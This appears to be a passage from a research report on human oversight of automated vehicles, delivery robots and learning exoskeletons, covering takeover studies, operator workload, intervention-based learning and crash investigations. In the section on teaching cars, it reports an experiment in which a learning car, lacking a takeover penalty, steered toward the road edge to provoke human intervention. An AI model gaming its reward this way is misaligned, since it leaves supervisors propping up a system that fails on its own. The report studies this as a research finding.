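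Even in the worst of those conditions, nearly half the drivers avoided a collision without a warning. Volunteers in a simulator probably expect something to go wrong, which would make them unusually good at taking over when a car fails without warning. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, got a much less encouraging result on a test track, where volunteers wrote emails, read books or did other things of their choice in a car that seemed to be driving itself. When the car drifted into the oncoming lane without alerting them, they noticed very late or not at all.

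### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can serve. It depends on two quantities, which *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) defines. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can carry on after a command before its performance drops noticeably. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Each robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to IT / (NT + IT), so:

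fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If a pavement robot travels for 540 seconds before it needs help, and the operator takes 60 seconds to help it, the fan-out is 540 / 60 + 1 = 10.

Ten such robots is the most one operator could supervise, and only if the operator never rested and the robots asked for help one at a time. In practice, requests overlap. If each of the ten independently needs help a tenth of the time, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. With five robots, the figure is 8 per cent. Both figures would be much higher in a thunderstorm, because the requests would no longer be independent.

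*Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how much help a single robot needed while learning four manual tasks. A robot handling test tubes needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work, and one handling a disk needed 21 seconds in 2,472. The researchers estimated that ten robots would occupy one operator for 31 per cent of the time with test tubes and 8.5 per cent with disks. Taken literally, these figures would allow one person to serve about 32 robots with test tubes, or 117 with disks. The researchers did not test even ten robots together, and they caution that averages do not limit how many robots may need help at once or how long they may wait for it.

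Experiments with people have produced much lower numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier research in which users sent simulated robots to search an area. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. In *Plan or not* (2014), operators directed a remote robot in a search-and-rescue task. The measured fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not, so even with planning, the robot took up more than 40 per cent of the operator's time.

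*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) compared 40 runs in which a person guided one robot with ten in which a person guided four at once. The robots had to push objects aside in a cluttered space, as they might in a warehouse. Guiding four at once cut the maximum operator time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but planning took slightly longer and the success rate fell slightly. This trade-off may be worthwhile in a warehouse, where a failed attempt wastes a few minutes, but it would be harder to accept for drones, which use up their batteries while they wait.

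Patel and Pinciroli (2019) studied 28 operators with eight real robots in *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*. Sharing robots among several supervisors reduces the load on each, but Patel and Pinciroli warn that the supervisors may lose engagement, awareness of the task, and trust in the system or in one another. A company that adds a second coordinator to relieve overload therefore also has to make clear who is watching which drone.

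These results vary so much because the robots, the tasks and the consequences of a mistake all differ. None of them justifies a general ratio for delivery drones or pavement robots, so the US drone proposal is right not to set one. But a manufacturer that works out its own ratio from average workload will probably set it too high.

### Delay and unfamiliar scenes

In remote driving, the delay includes the time the vehicle takes to respond as well as the time the video takes to arrive. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the vehicle's steering over about 250 seconds of driving. The combined delay from the network and the steering system was usually low but reached 750 milliseconds. The researchers considered the system safe below 20 km/h. At 20 km/h, the vehicle travels about four metres during the longest delay, compared with more than ten metres at 50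 km/h. They based their judgement of this limit on the measurements and did not test different drivers with different delays.

Remote drivers cope better with a steady delay than with one that keeps changing, according to earlier research cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026). A driver can learn to turn the wheel a little early if the delay is always 0.2 seconds, but not if it varies unpredictably between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds. A rule that limits only the average delay would therefore miss much of the problem.

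*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) tested how delay affects lane keeping and found that performance did not decline in proportion to it, so doubling the delay may do more than double the harm. However, a camera-based controller did the steering, and a person might slow down or anticipate a bend where the controller did not.

*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions on Las Vegas streets when a safety driver in the vehicle had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. The researchers say that delay and the loss of the physical feedback a driver normally gets from a car affect perception and control. They recommend targeted training and better equipment. Calculating a failure rate would also require the distance driven.

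Few studies have directly measured how long a remote person takes to understand an unfamiliar scene. The 12 to 15 seconds that distracted drivers needed to check their mirrors and speed is a rough guide, but those drivers were sitting in the car and had seen the road before they looked away. A remote assistant may be connected to a van in a street they have never seen, without knowing what happened a minute earlier, and could well need longer.

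The time an operator needs to understand a new scene also affects workload. Suppose a robot runs for 540 seconds between requests, and its operator needs 30 seconds to solve each problem. The fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can handle, is 19. If the operator first needs 15 seconds to understand the scene, the fan-out falls to 13. An experiment that keeps showing operators the same street would miss most of this extra time.

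### Rare failures after months of use

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft, each participant went through nine takeovers, and each request came within 30 to 60 seconds of the automation starting. The drivers in Leeds met a hazard or potential hazard about once a minute. Such designs produce plenty of data, but participants also learn to expect trouble. In the meta-analysis, a single earlier takeover made drivers a second faster, and being able to anticipate the request made them about half a second faster.

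The Gothenburg experiment came closer to ordinary use because the automation worked well for 30 minutes before a single failure. But a researcher sat in the back seat, and a commuter may have gone hundreds of hours without needing to intervene. A simulator cannot reproduce the habits that commuter has formed, such as when they reach for their phone or how long they wait for the car to brake.

Simulated danger also feels less serious than real danger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could discourage a fast response, so simulator times may be too long in some cases, while practice and expectation make them too short in others. These errors may not cancel out, so Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of an effect more than the exact number of seconds. Simulator studies are good evidence that holding a phone slows a driver's response, but much weaker evidence that ten seconds is enough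 for a driver who has not had to take over for months.

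## Experiments on people who teach or wear a learning machine

A driver who takes over from a faulty car only has to get it out of danger, but someone teaching the car must do this with steering that is also a good example for it to copy. Some exoskeletons learn from the wearer's breathing or movement, so the wearer can teach them without making any decisions.

### How a machine learns from intervention

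The methods in this family share a loop that runs several times a second:

1. The machine observes its surroundings and selects an action, such as a steering angle.
2. A person watches and decides whether to let it go ahead.
3. If the action looks dangerous or pointless, the person takes over and demonstrates a better one.
4. The software stores the situation and the person's action, usually with the action it would have taken itself.
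5. The software updates, so that it becomes more likely to act as the person did and, in most of the newer methods, less likely to repeat the action that the person rejected.

The older alternative is for the machine to learn from a numerical reward. Engineers write a scoring rule, such as points for progress and a penalty for each crash, and the machine tries actions until its score improves. This needs no teacher, but the machine has to crash many times to learn to avoid crashing, and a badly written rule may reward the wrong behaviour.

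A machine can also copy recorded demonstrations, which avoids crashes during training. However, a good driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer away from it. A small error then takes the machine into a situation the recordings don't cover, where it makes a bigger error. Human interventions supply the missing examples because they happen where the machine goes wrong.

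### Teaching a car to drive

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced a human-gated version of an earlier method, DAgger, in which the driver decides when to take over and keeps control until the car is safe again. The original DAgger chooses at random from moment to moment whether the person's action or the machine's takes effect. Drivers whose steering works only some of the time feel a lag and may overcorrect, which gives the machine bad examples to learn from.

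Kelly and colleagues taught a real car to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. A safety driver monitored the car while another driver taught it through a second steering wheel. Training began with 10,000 recorded examples, and interventions added at most 10,000 more. In the final test, the human-gated car had no collisions and never left the road. A car trained only on recordings had one collision and left the road six times, and one trained with the original DAgger had one collision and left the road once. But the reported rates imply that the two comparison cars drove only about a kilometre each, so the results are weak evidence about safety, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge.

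Bolei Zhou's group then developed methods that also learn from the rejected actions. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new roads and traffic. In each of three training runs of about 50 minutes, one person sat at a steering wheel and controlled the car for 28 per cent of the time. The cars then completed 83 per cent of drives on unfamiliar roads without a teacher.

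The method penalises the car for needing a takeover. When Li and colleagues removed this penalty, the car learned to head for the edge of the road, because this made the person take over and the software rated the person's actions highly. When tested without a person supervising, the car completed no drives. A learning machine can therefore come to depend on its supervisor, and this dependence is hard to see while the supervisor is doing the job well.

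Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) simplified the method in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. Their software gives the person's action a value of +1 and the rejected action −1. It then passes the values of demonstrated actions back to earlier moments, including those when nobody intervened, so the car also learns from the driving that its teacher accepted. The teachers were five students with driving licences and video game experience, who each had to complete at least ten successful practice drives before the main experiment.

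Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, reduced the teacher's work further by showing them where the car was heading over the next second. The software also applies each correction to the next few predicted moments, assuming it would still be right. Extending corrections by four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best. Extending them much further made the cars drive worse, since the right steering angle now may be wrong half a second later. After 10,000 training steps, the cars completed 76 per cent of test drives, compared with 46 per cent for proxy value propagation after the same amount of training.

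| Method | Where | Teachers | Human effort | Crashes in training | Result without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | Real car, simulated obstacles | One driver at a second wheel | 10,000 recorded examples and up to 10,000 corrections | Not reported | No collisions in a very short test |
| Human-AI copilot optimisation | MetaDrive, steering wheel | One per run, three runs | 8,316 of 30,000 steps | 30 | 83% of drives completed, 0.79 crashes per drive |
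| Proxy value propagation | MetaDrive, keyboard | Five students in the study | 14,600 of 40,000 steps | 77 | 86% completed, 0.90 crashes per drive |
| Predictive preference learning | MetaDrive, gamepad | Five students | 2,900 of 10,000 steps, in 12 minutes | No total reported | 76% completed |
| Numerical reward (SAC, a standard algorithm) | MetaDrive | None | None | 2,760 | 82% completed, 0.73 crashes per drive |

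The crash totals are the main safety result, and Li and colleagues emphasise that their method's total is about a hundredth of those for reward-based methods. But the reward-trained car in the table practised for a million steps. Per 1,000 steps, it crashed 2.8 times, compared with once for copilot optimisation and 1.9 times for proxy value propagation. Another reward-based algorithm, TD3, crashed only 1.7 times per 1,000 steps in the same simulator. The teachers reduced crashes mostly by making training much shorter. This is a real benefit, but even with a person supervising, the car crashed 30 times in 50 minutes, or once every 100 seconds, which would be intolerable on a public road.

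Human teaching did not produce a safer car by the end of training. The TD3 car, which learned by trial and error, had 0.47 crashes per test drive, about half as many as the car taught with proxy value propagation, although it completed fewer drives. A person driving alone in Li and colleagues' study had 0.16 crashes per drive. The completion rates show that a short period of teaching can match the performance achieved by a very long period of trial and error.

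### Delivery robots outside the simulator

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, used a similar method on two real robots, a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot. The delivery robot learned from camera and depth images to travel along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. Training finished within 15 minutes and required about seven minutes of supervision. The comparison robot learned by copying a similar amount of recorded demonstration. Each robot had 20 attempts at each task.

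| Task | Taught by intervention | Copied recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Travel down an empty corridor | 100% | 25% |
| Pass fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Avoid a person walking nearby | 90% | 45% |
| Stop when a person suddenly appears, then continue | 100% | 60% |

The last two tasks are directly relevant to safety, and the advantage over copying is large. But even with 20 successful emergency stops, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent. The researchers do not report how many people taught the robots or how often the robots hit something during training, so the study provides little evidence about how safe the teaching itself is.

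Pavements are much harder for robots to navigate than corridors. In *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), He, Liu and colleagues first trained a navigation system on data that included 300 hours of people remotely driving 281 pavement robots. That version completed 42 per cent of its simulated journeys. They then let a robot drive itself while a remote operator watched and corrected unsafe or inconsiderate movements. These corrections filled about 13,000 frames, or 11 minutes at 20 frames a second, and the team added artificial corrections from a path-planning program. Tuning the system on both sets of corrections reduced the reported intervention rate by 40 per cent.

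In this arrangement the remote supervisor is also the teacher. Delivery companies may find this attractive because they already pay people to watch the robots. However, if the supervisor intervenes less often, the robot may have improved or the supervisor may have started to tolerate its behaviour. Companies would need an independent count of collisions and near misses to know which has happened.

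### How much depends on the teacher

In their analysis of proxy value propagation, Peng and colleagues set an upper limit on how often the car and its teacher together do something undesirable:

chance of an undesired action per step ≤ κ + ε × ψ

Here κ is the share of steps at which the machine errs and the teacher does not step in, ε is the chance that the teacher's own action is wrong, and ψ is the share of steps that the teacher controls. If κ is 0.001, ε is 0.002 and ψ is 0.3, the limit is 0.0016, or 48 undesired actions in 30,000 steps, of which 30 are errors that the teacher missed. As the machine improves, the teacher takes over less often and the second term shrinks. Safety then depends increasingly on whether the teacher catches rare errors on an uneventful screen, a vigilance task that Bainbridge considered people bad at.

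The formula assumes that both error rates are small, but it doesn't show that real teachers achieve this. Peng and colleagues assume that teachers are attentive and always demonstrate the desired action, and say that poor demonstrations damage learning. Cai and colleagues assume that the teacher always knows the best correction and performs it accurately. Kelly and colleagues warn against using their method where the teacher cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

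Several results suggest that these assumptions matter a good deal. Cars trained with copilot optimisation completed 83 per cent of test drives in Li and colleagues' study, but only 14 per cent when Peng and colleagues had teachers use a keyboard instead of a steering wheel. The second figure comes from a single run, and the teachers may also have differed, so the keyboard may not fully explain the drop. In Li and colleagues' tests, a car whose teacher intervened less often completed only 40 per cent, again in one run. Peng and colleagues found that random variation in the car's steering tired the teachers and made its errors hard to correct. Adding such variation cut the share of drives completed from 73 to 20 per cent in CARLA, another driving simulator.

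Teachers also pass on habits they do not intend to teach. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the teachers usually rescued the cars by slowing them down, so the cars learned to drive slowly and give way too often at junctions.

Because people take time to react, the car may already have begun to correct itself when a person takes over, and the software then penalises a correct action. When Li and colleagues applied the same penalty to every takeover, the car learned not to move. They avoided this by making the penalty depend on how far the car's action differed from the person's.

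Researchers often replace human teachers with software to save time. The software they commonly use intervenes as soon as the robot chooses a poor action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three object-handling tasks. These teachers tended to wait until the robot had stopped making progress, and their corrections were often worse than the best available action. Some corrections also pulled the robot towards a different but equally valid solution, such as grasping an object from the other side.

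The method therefore treats corrections as hints about what to try, and uses a score for completing the task to decide what the robot keeps. It raised success rates by 10 to 50 per cent over competing methods. Intervening only once progress stalls does little harm when a robot arm is fumbling with an object, but it would be too late when a car is approaching a cyclist. The finding also matters for the project on CPS-VO, which plans to evaluate its learning methods partly on digital copies of human behaviour. If these copies intervene more promptly or consistently than people do, the methods will look better than they are.

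Owners of ordinary cars would probably be less reliable teachers than the students. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) rejects this kind of learning for everyday use because average drivers cannot be expected to intervene as consistently as an expert. *InterPReT* (2026) recruited less specialised teachers for a simulated race car. Of the 34 people in its analysis, 29 had little or no experience of developing AI. The researchers excluded another participant whose performance was more than three standard deviations from the average. Excluding outliers is common when comparing methods, but a safety argument must also cover unusual teachers, and no rule yet sets a minimum standard for them.

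Letting the machine request help is one way to ease the burden. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and measured doubt by how much the networks disagreed. They set a threshold based on the level of doubt at which the person had typically intervened late in training. In simulation, cars that started in situations below this threshold collided about one-twelfth as often as those that started above it. They used the threshold to assess the finished system and did not test whether a person could respond to a request in time.

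Zhou's group found in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) that a fixed uncertainty threshold is a poor match for when people actually intervene. Their software instead learns to predict when the teacher would step in, so the teacher doesn't have to watch continuously. However, a teacher who has looked away needs time to understand the scene, as does the fallback user of an automated car.

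### Exoskeletons that search for the right setting

In the best-known exoskeleton experiments, the wearer walks while the device tries settings and measures their effect. This method, called human-in-the-loop optimisation, does not rely on interventions. It is closer to learning from a numerical reward, which here is based on the wearer's energy use.

Juanjuan Zhang, Fiers and colleagues (2017) established the method in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance during walking*. Their device helped one ankle push off from the ground. Four numbers described the help: the peak twisting force, when it came, how quickly the force built up and how quickly it faded. A mask measured the wearer's breathing to estimate energy use. Because breathing responds slowly to a change in effort, each setting took two minutes to assess. After testing eight settings, the software chose another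 eight near the ones that had worked best, and it repeated this for about an hour of walking.

The 11 healthy participants used 24 per cent less energy on average with their personal settings than with the device's assistance switched off. The best settings differed considerably between people, which is the main argument for personalising the device. The device adds weight to the leg even when its assistance is off, so the saving compared with ordinary shoes would be smaller.

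Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) moved the search for better settings outdoors in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*. They replaced the breathing mask with sensors on a portable ankle device, and used a model trained on laboratory data to estimate from the wearer's movements which settings were better. After an hour of ordinary walking in public, ten healthy participants walked 9 per cent faster and used 17 per cent less energy over a given distance than in normal shoes.

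In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation* (2024), Luo, Jiang and colleagues in Hao Su's group trained a controller for a hip exoskeleton without human participants, using a computer model of the human skeleton and muscles. Linked neural networks learned to move the simulated body, coordinate its muscles and control the exoskeleton. The team then put the controller on a real device without tuning it to each wearer. In tests with eight healthy people, it reduced their energy use by 24 per cent when walking, 13 per cent when running and 15 per cent when climbing stairs.

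Training in simulation is safer because it spares people the early mistakes of a learning machine. The energy savings measure performance, not safety. None of these three studies had enough participants to find out whether wearers fall less often, and none tested whether a wearer could stop the device after an unexpected movement. The controller also depends more on the computer model when nobody takes part in the training. If the model represents a healthy body, the controller may respond badly to a leg that stiffens involuntarily after a stroke.

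### Results with older people and patients

Finding the best assistance settings is more demanding for older people, even when they are healthy. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy for older adults* (2024), Lakmazaheri and colleagues tested optimised ankle assistance on ten healthy people over 65, who walked 8 per cent faster and used energy at a 19 per cent lower rate than when the device provided no force. Training and optimisation took about four hours in total, which many stroke patients could manage only over several visits.

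Awad, Esquenazi and colleagues (2020) tested the ReStore, a soft exosuit that assists a weak ankle, in a safety trial. Forty-four people with one-sided weakness after a stroke used it under clinical supervision, and 36 completed all five days of training. The researchers recorded no device-related falls or serious adverse events, but with only 44 people, the true rate of serious events could still be as high as 7 per cent. Maximum walking speed rose by 0.10 metres per second with the device and 0.07 without it. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of that gain came from the suit and how much from practice.

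In *Soft robotic apparel to avert freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease* (2024), Kim, Porciuncula and colleagues studied one patient, a 73-year-old man whose feet often seemed to stick to the floor as he walked. Over five visits in six months, a garment that helped lift his thighs reduced the share of indoor walking time he spent frozen from 39 per cent to zero. Freezing can lead to falls, so the effect may matter for safety, but the study is far too small to measure falls.

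### When help reduces the patient's effort

Saving the wearer's energy is a sensible goal for a hiker or a warehouse worker, but it can be the wrong one in therapy, because the setting that uses the least energy may be the one in which the patient does the least.

Israel, Campbell and colleagues (2006) measured how much energy people with partial spinal cord injuries used while walking on a treadmill. Participants used less energy when a robot guided their legs than when a therapist helped them. The gap narrowed when the researchers asked them to try as hard as they could. Patients could therefore exert themselves with the robot, but they tended to let it do more of the work unless they were urged to try harder.

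Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008) found similar behaviour with a robot that supports the arm after a stroke. Its controller learned how much force each patient needed to complete a movement. Patients reduced their own effort as the robot took over, which the researchers call "slacking". The remedy was to make the robot's assistance fade whenever the patient was moving accurately. In simplified form:

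next assistance = (1 − f) × current assistance + g × error

The fading rate is f, and g determines how strongly the robot responds to a mistake. If f is zero, the assistance never falls once the error reaches zero, even if the patient has stopped trying. If f is 0.1, the assistance halves in about seven accurate movements, so the patient has to contribute more or the error returns. Patients did more of the work when the assistance faded, but this does not by itself show that they recovered better.

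Trials of recovery have been less encouraging. Hornby, Campbell and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 48 people who could walk after a stroke to 12 sessions with either a robot that guided their legs or a therapist who helped only as needed. The group trained by therapists gained more walking speed. This supports the worry about excessive help, although the training also differed in other ways, such as how freely patients could move their hips.

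A robot that adapts its help to the patient does not guarantee a benefit. *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)* (Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest trial, which recruited 770 patients in the United Kingdom. One group trained with a robot that adjusted its assistance to their performance, another had the same amount of extra therapy from people, and the third had usual care. After three months, 44 per cent of the robot group had reached the trial's target for arm function, compared with 50 per cent of the extra-therapy group and 42 per cent of the usual-care group. The differences were not statistically significant.

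RATULS also collected better safety data than most robot studies. Serious adverse events affected 15 per cent of the robot group, 13 per cent of the extra-therapy group and 8 per cent of the usual-care group, but the investigators attributed none to the training. These patients were seated, however, so the result does not apply to an exoskeleton whose wearer may fall.

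## Service records and accident investigations

American insurers have claims data on cars whose owners have used driver assistance for years. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compared such cars with similar ones that lacked the technology. They found little evidence that it prevents crashes, and IIHS president David Harkey called it a convenience feature like heated seats (IIHS, 2024).

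CleanTechnica (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control did not reduce claims further, nor did adding Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. An earlier bulletin, HLDI (2019), had credited ProPILOT with preventing crashes, so early claims data on a new system can mislead.

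According to AutoInformed, claims data do not record whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. Drivers mostly use these systems on fast roads, so many car-park bumps in the data could hide a real benefit. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, counting only the rear-end and lane-departure crashes that driver assistance might prevent. Rogues with ProPILOT had fewer of these crashes on motorways. But they also had fewer on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system, so something else about the cars or their owners may explain the difference.

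The studies do not show that driver assistance causes crashes either. If it made drivers as inattentive as the European Transport Safety Council fears, claims should have risen unless something offset the effect. Steadier following distances may have offset the effect of some inattention, but the two effects cannot be separated without knowing when the system was on. The cars in these studies also required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so the results do not settle the dispute over hands-off driving.

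### Tesla's 2023 recall

NHTSA began investigating crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in 2021. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the note that closed the investigation, sorts 467 crashes by type. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's controls for keeping drivers engaged were ineffective and had left a "critical safety gap", according to The Washington Times (2024).

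Tesla had already issued a recall in December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, according to the agency's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and sent more than two million cars a software update meant to keep drivers attentive.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate. One concern was that owners had to opt in to part of it and drivers could easily reverse it. The journalist Andrew Hawkins reported in *Tesla vehicles kept crashing even after the Autopilot software updates, NHTSA says* that at least 20 cars with the update had crashed by then. Twenty crashes among two million cars do not by themselves show that the update failed. NHTSA would need to compare the crash rate per mile with Autopilot on before and after the update.

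By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is a very high completion rate for a recall, but it does not show whether the cars' drivers now watch the road.

### Waymo's crash record

In February 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) asked seven companies that run or test driverless vehicles about their remote staff. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sits on the Senate committee that oversees transport. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), a letter from the driverless truck company Aurora.

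According to Waymo's letter, its robotaxis had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas over their first 127 million driverless miles. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had since analysed more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026, and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The two percentages cover different kinds of crash, so the lower figure does not mean that the cars became less safe.

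Waymo produced both comparisons itself, and the results depend on which human drivers it chose. But the differences are so large that a moderate error in the comparison group would not remove them. Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 270 million miles.

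Remote staff were available to help Waymo's cars throughout those miles, so the comparison measures the car and its staff together. It cannot show how safe the car would be with fewer or less skilled assistants. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the safety of this combination is what matters. By that standard Waymo does well, at least for injuries. However, crash counts leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash, such as driving past a school bus while children are boarding.

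### What the companies told the Senate

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. About half were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously. When a car sends a request, an available assistant responds, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next request from any car. A US-based team handles collisions and contact with the police.

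The table combines the letters with later answers in the Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). A dash means neither document gives a figure.

| Company | Can staff move the vehicle directly? | One-way delay | Where staff work | Length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | — | Texas and Pennsylvania | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan | 7 hours 45 minutes |
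| Motional | No | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Nevada | — |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | United States | — |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | — | Texas and California | About 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | Only with a 2 mph tool for clearing a fast lane, so far unused outside training | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 9 hours |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | United States | — |

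Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped.

None of the seven companies would say how often their vehicles need help. Waymo and Tesla called this information a trade secret, and Nuro said that disclosing details of its operations could create security weaknesses. May Mobility argued that published figures could mislead because its rate changes quickly and companies count sessions differently. Waymo added that its cars resolve most of their requests for help before an assistant answers. Motional gave a partial answer about the kind of help, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent.

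The Office of Senator Markey replied that companies which make bold claims about autonomy owe the public this figure. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, had been more open. In November 2023 it said that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time and that each assistant served 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, helping cars would have taken 30 to 80 per cent of an assistant's time, and at the upper end cars would often have had to wait.

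Waymo's own figures imply that its cars receive less than 11 seconds of human attention per mile on average. Seventy assistants are on duty around the clock, providing 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet drives more than 4 million miles in that time. The 11-second limit assumes that every assistant is always busy. The true figure must be lower because staff need time between requests.

The companies are right that the number of requests alone is a poor measure of safety. A car may request help often because it is good at detecting situations it can't handle, or rarely because it fails to detect them. It would be more useful to know how often an answer changes what the car does, and how often such an answer is wrong. If Waymo's cars made one request every 20 miles that changed what they did, they would make 200,000 a week, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 20 wrong answers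 a week. May Mobility reasonably objects that companies count requests inconsistently, but regulators could set a common definition and collect the figures in confidence.

Senator Markey's criticism of Waymo's overseas staff is weaker on delay than on qualifications. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) cites research that found a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous in remote driving, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous in remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second in the link matters little if an assistant takes several seconds to answer. Waymo's Philippine staff hold local driving licences and learn American road rules in training, whereas nearly all the other companies' assistants have US licences. The office has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing a bill on location, delay, qualifications and reporting.

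### Drivers who stopped watching

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, and ignored her earlier positions each time it changed its classification. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before it happened, but Uber had programmed it to wait another second before braking hard, to prevent unnecessary stops. The employee had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

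Federal investigators named the employee's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its test drivers and its failure to guard against their complacency. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The investigators recommended that regulators review companies' safety plans before allowing tests on public roads, and that Uber adopt a proper safety management system. Uber went back to two people per car.

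Ford's BlueCruise puts ordinary owners in a similar position. It is a hands-free Level 2 system, so the driver must still watch for hazards, as *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* explains. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends changes but cannot order them.

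On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in roadworks in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor the system braked or steered before the impacts, according to Collision Repair Mag.

The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to a driver who had been drinking, was probably using a phone and relied too heavily on Ford's BlueCruise system. The car was travelling about 27 mph over the limit, and the board criticised Ford for letting BlueCruise operate at that speed. Drivers could also turn off automatic emergency braking while using the system, Shepardson reports. Ford pointed to the driver's drinking and said it would take the recommendations seriously. Alcohol makes this crash a poor guide to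 how sober drivers behave. But drink-driving is foreseeable, and Ford could have limited the speed without relying on the driver's attention.

The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. It called for federal performance standards, better detection of distraction, less speeding with BlueCruise on, and equipment that records crash data and reports crashes automatically. Such records could help fill the gap in the insurance studies. Better detection might have caught the phone use in Philadelphia, but it would not help drivers who watch the road and still expect the car to brake, like those who crashed in the Gothenburg experiment.

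### Remote staff who gave or received too little information

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so traffic in both directions had to wait. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"

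An automated car illegally passed a school bus that was loading students after the assistant answered "No", according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or made recommendations.

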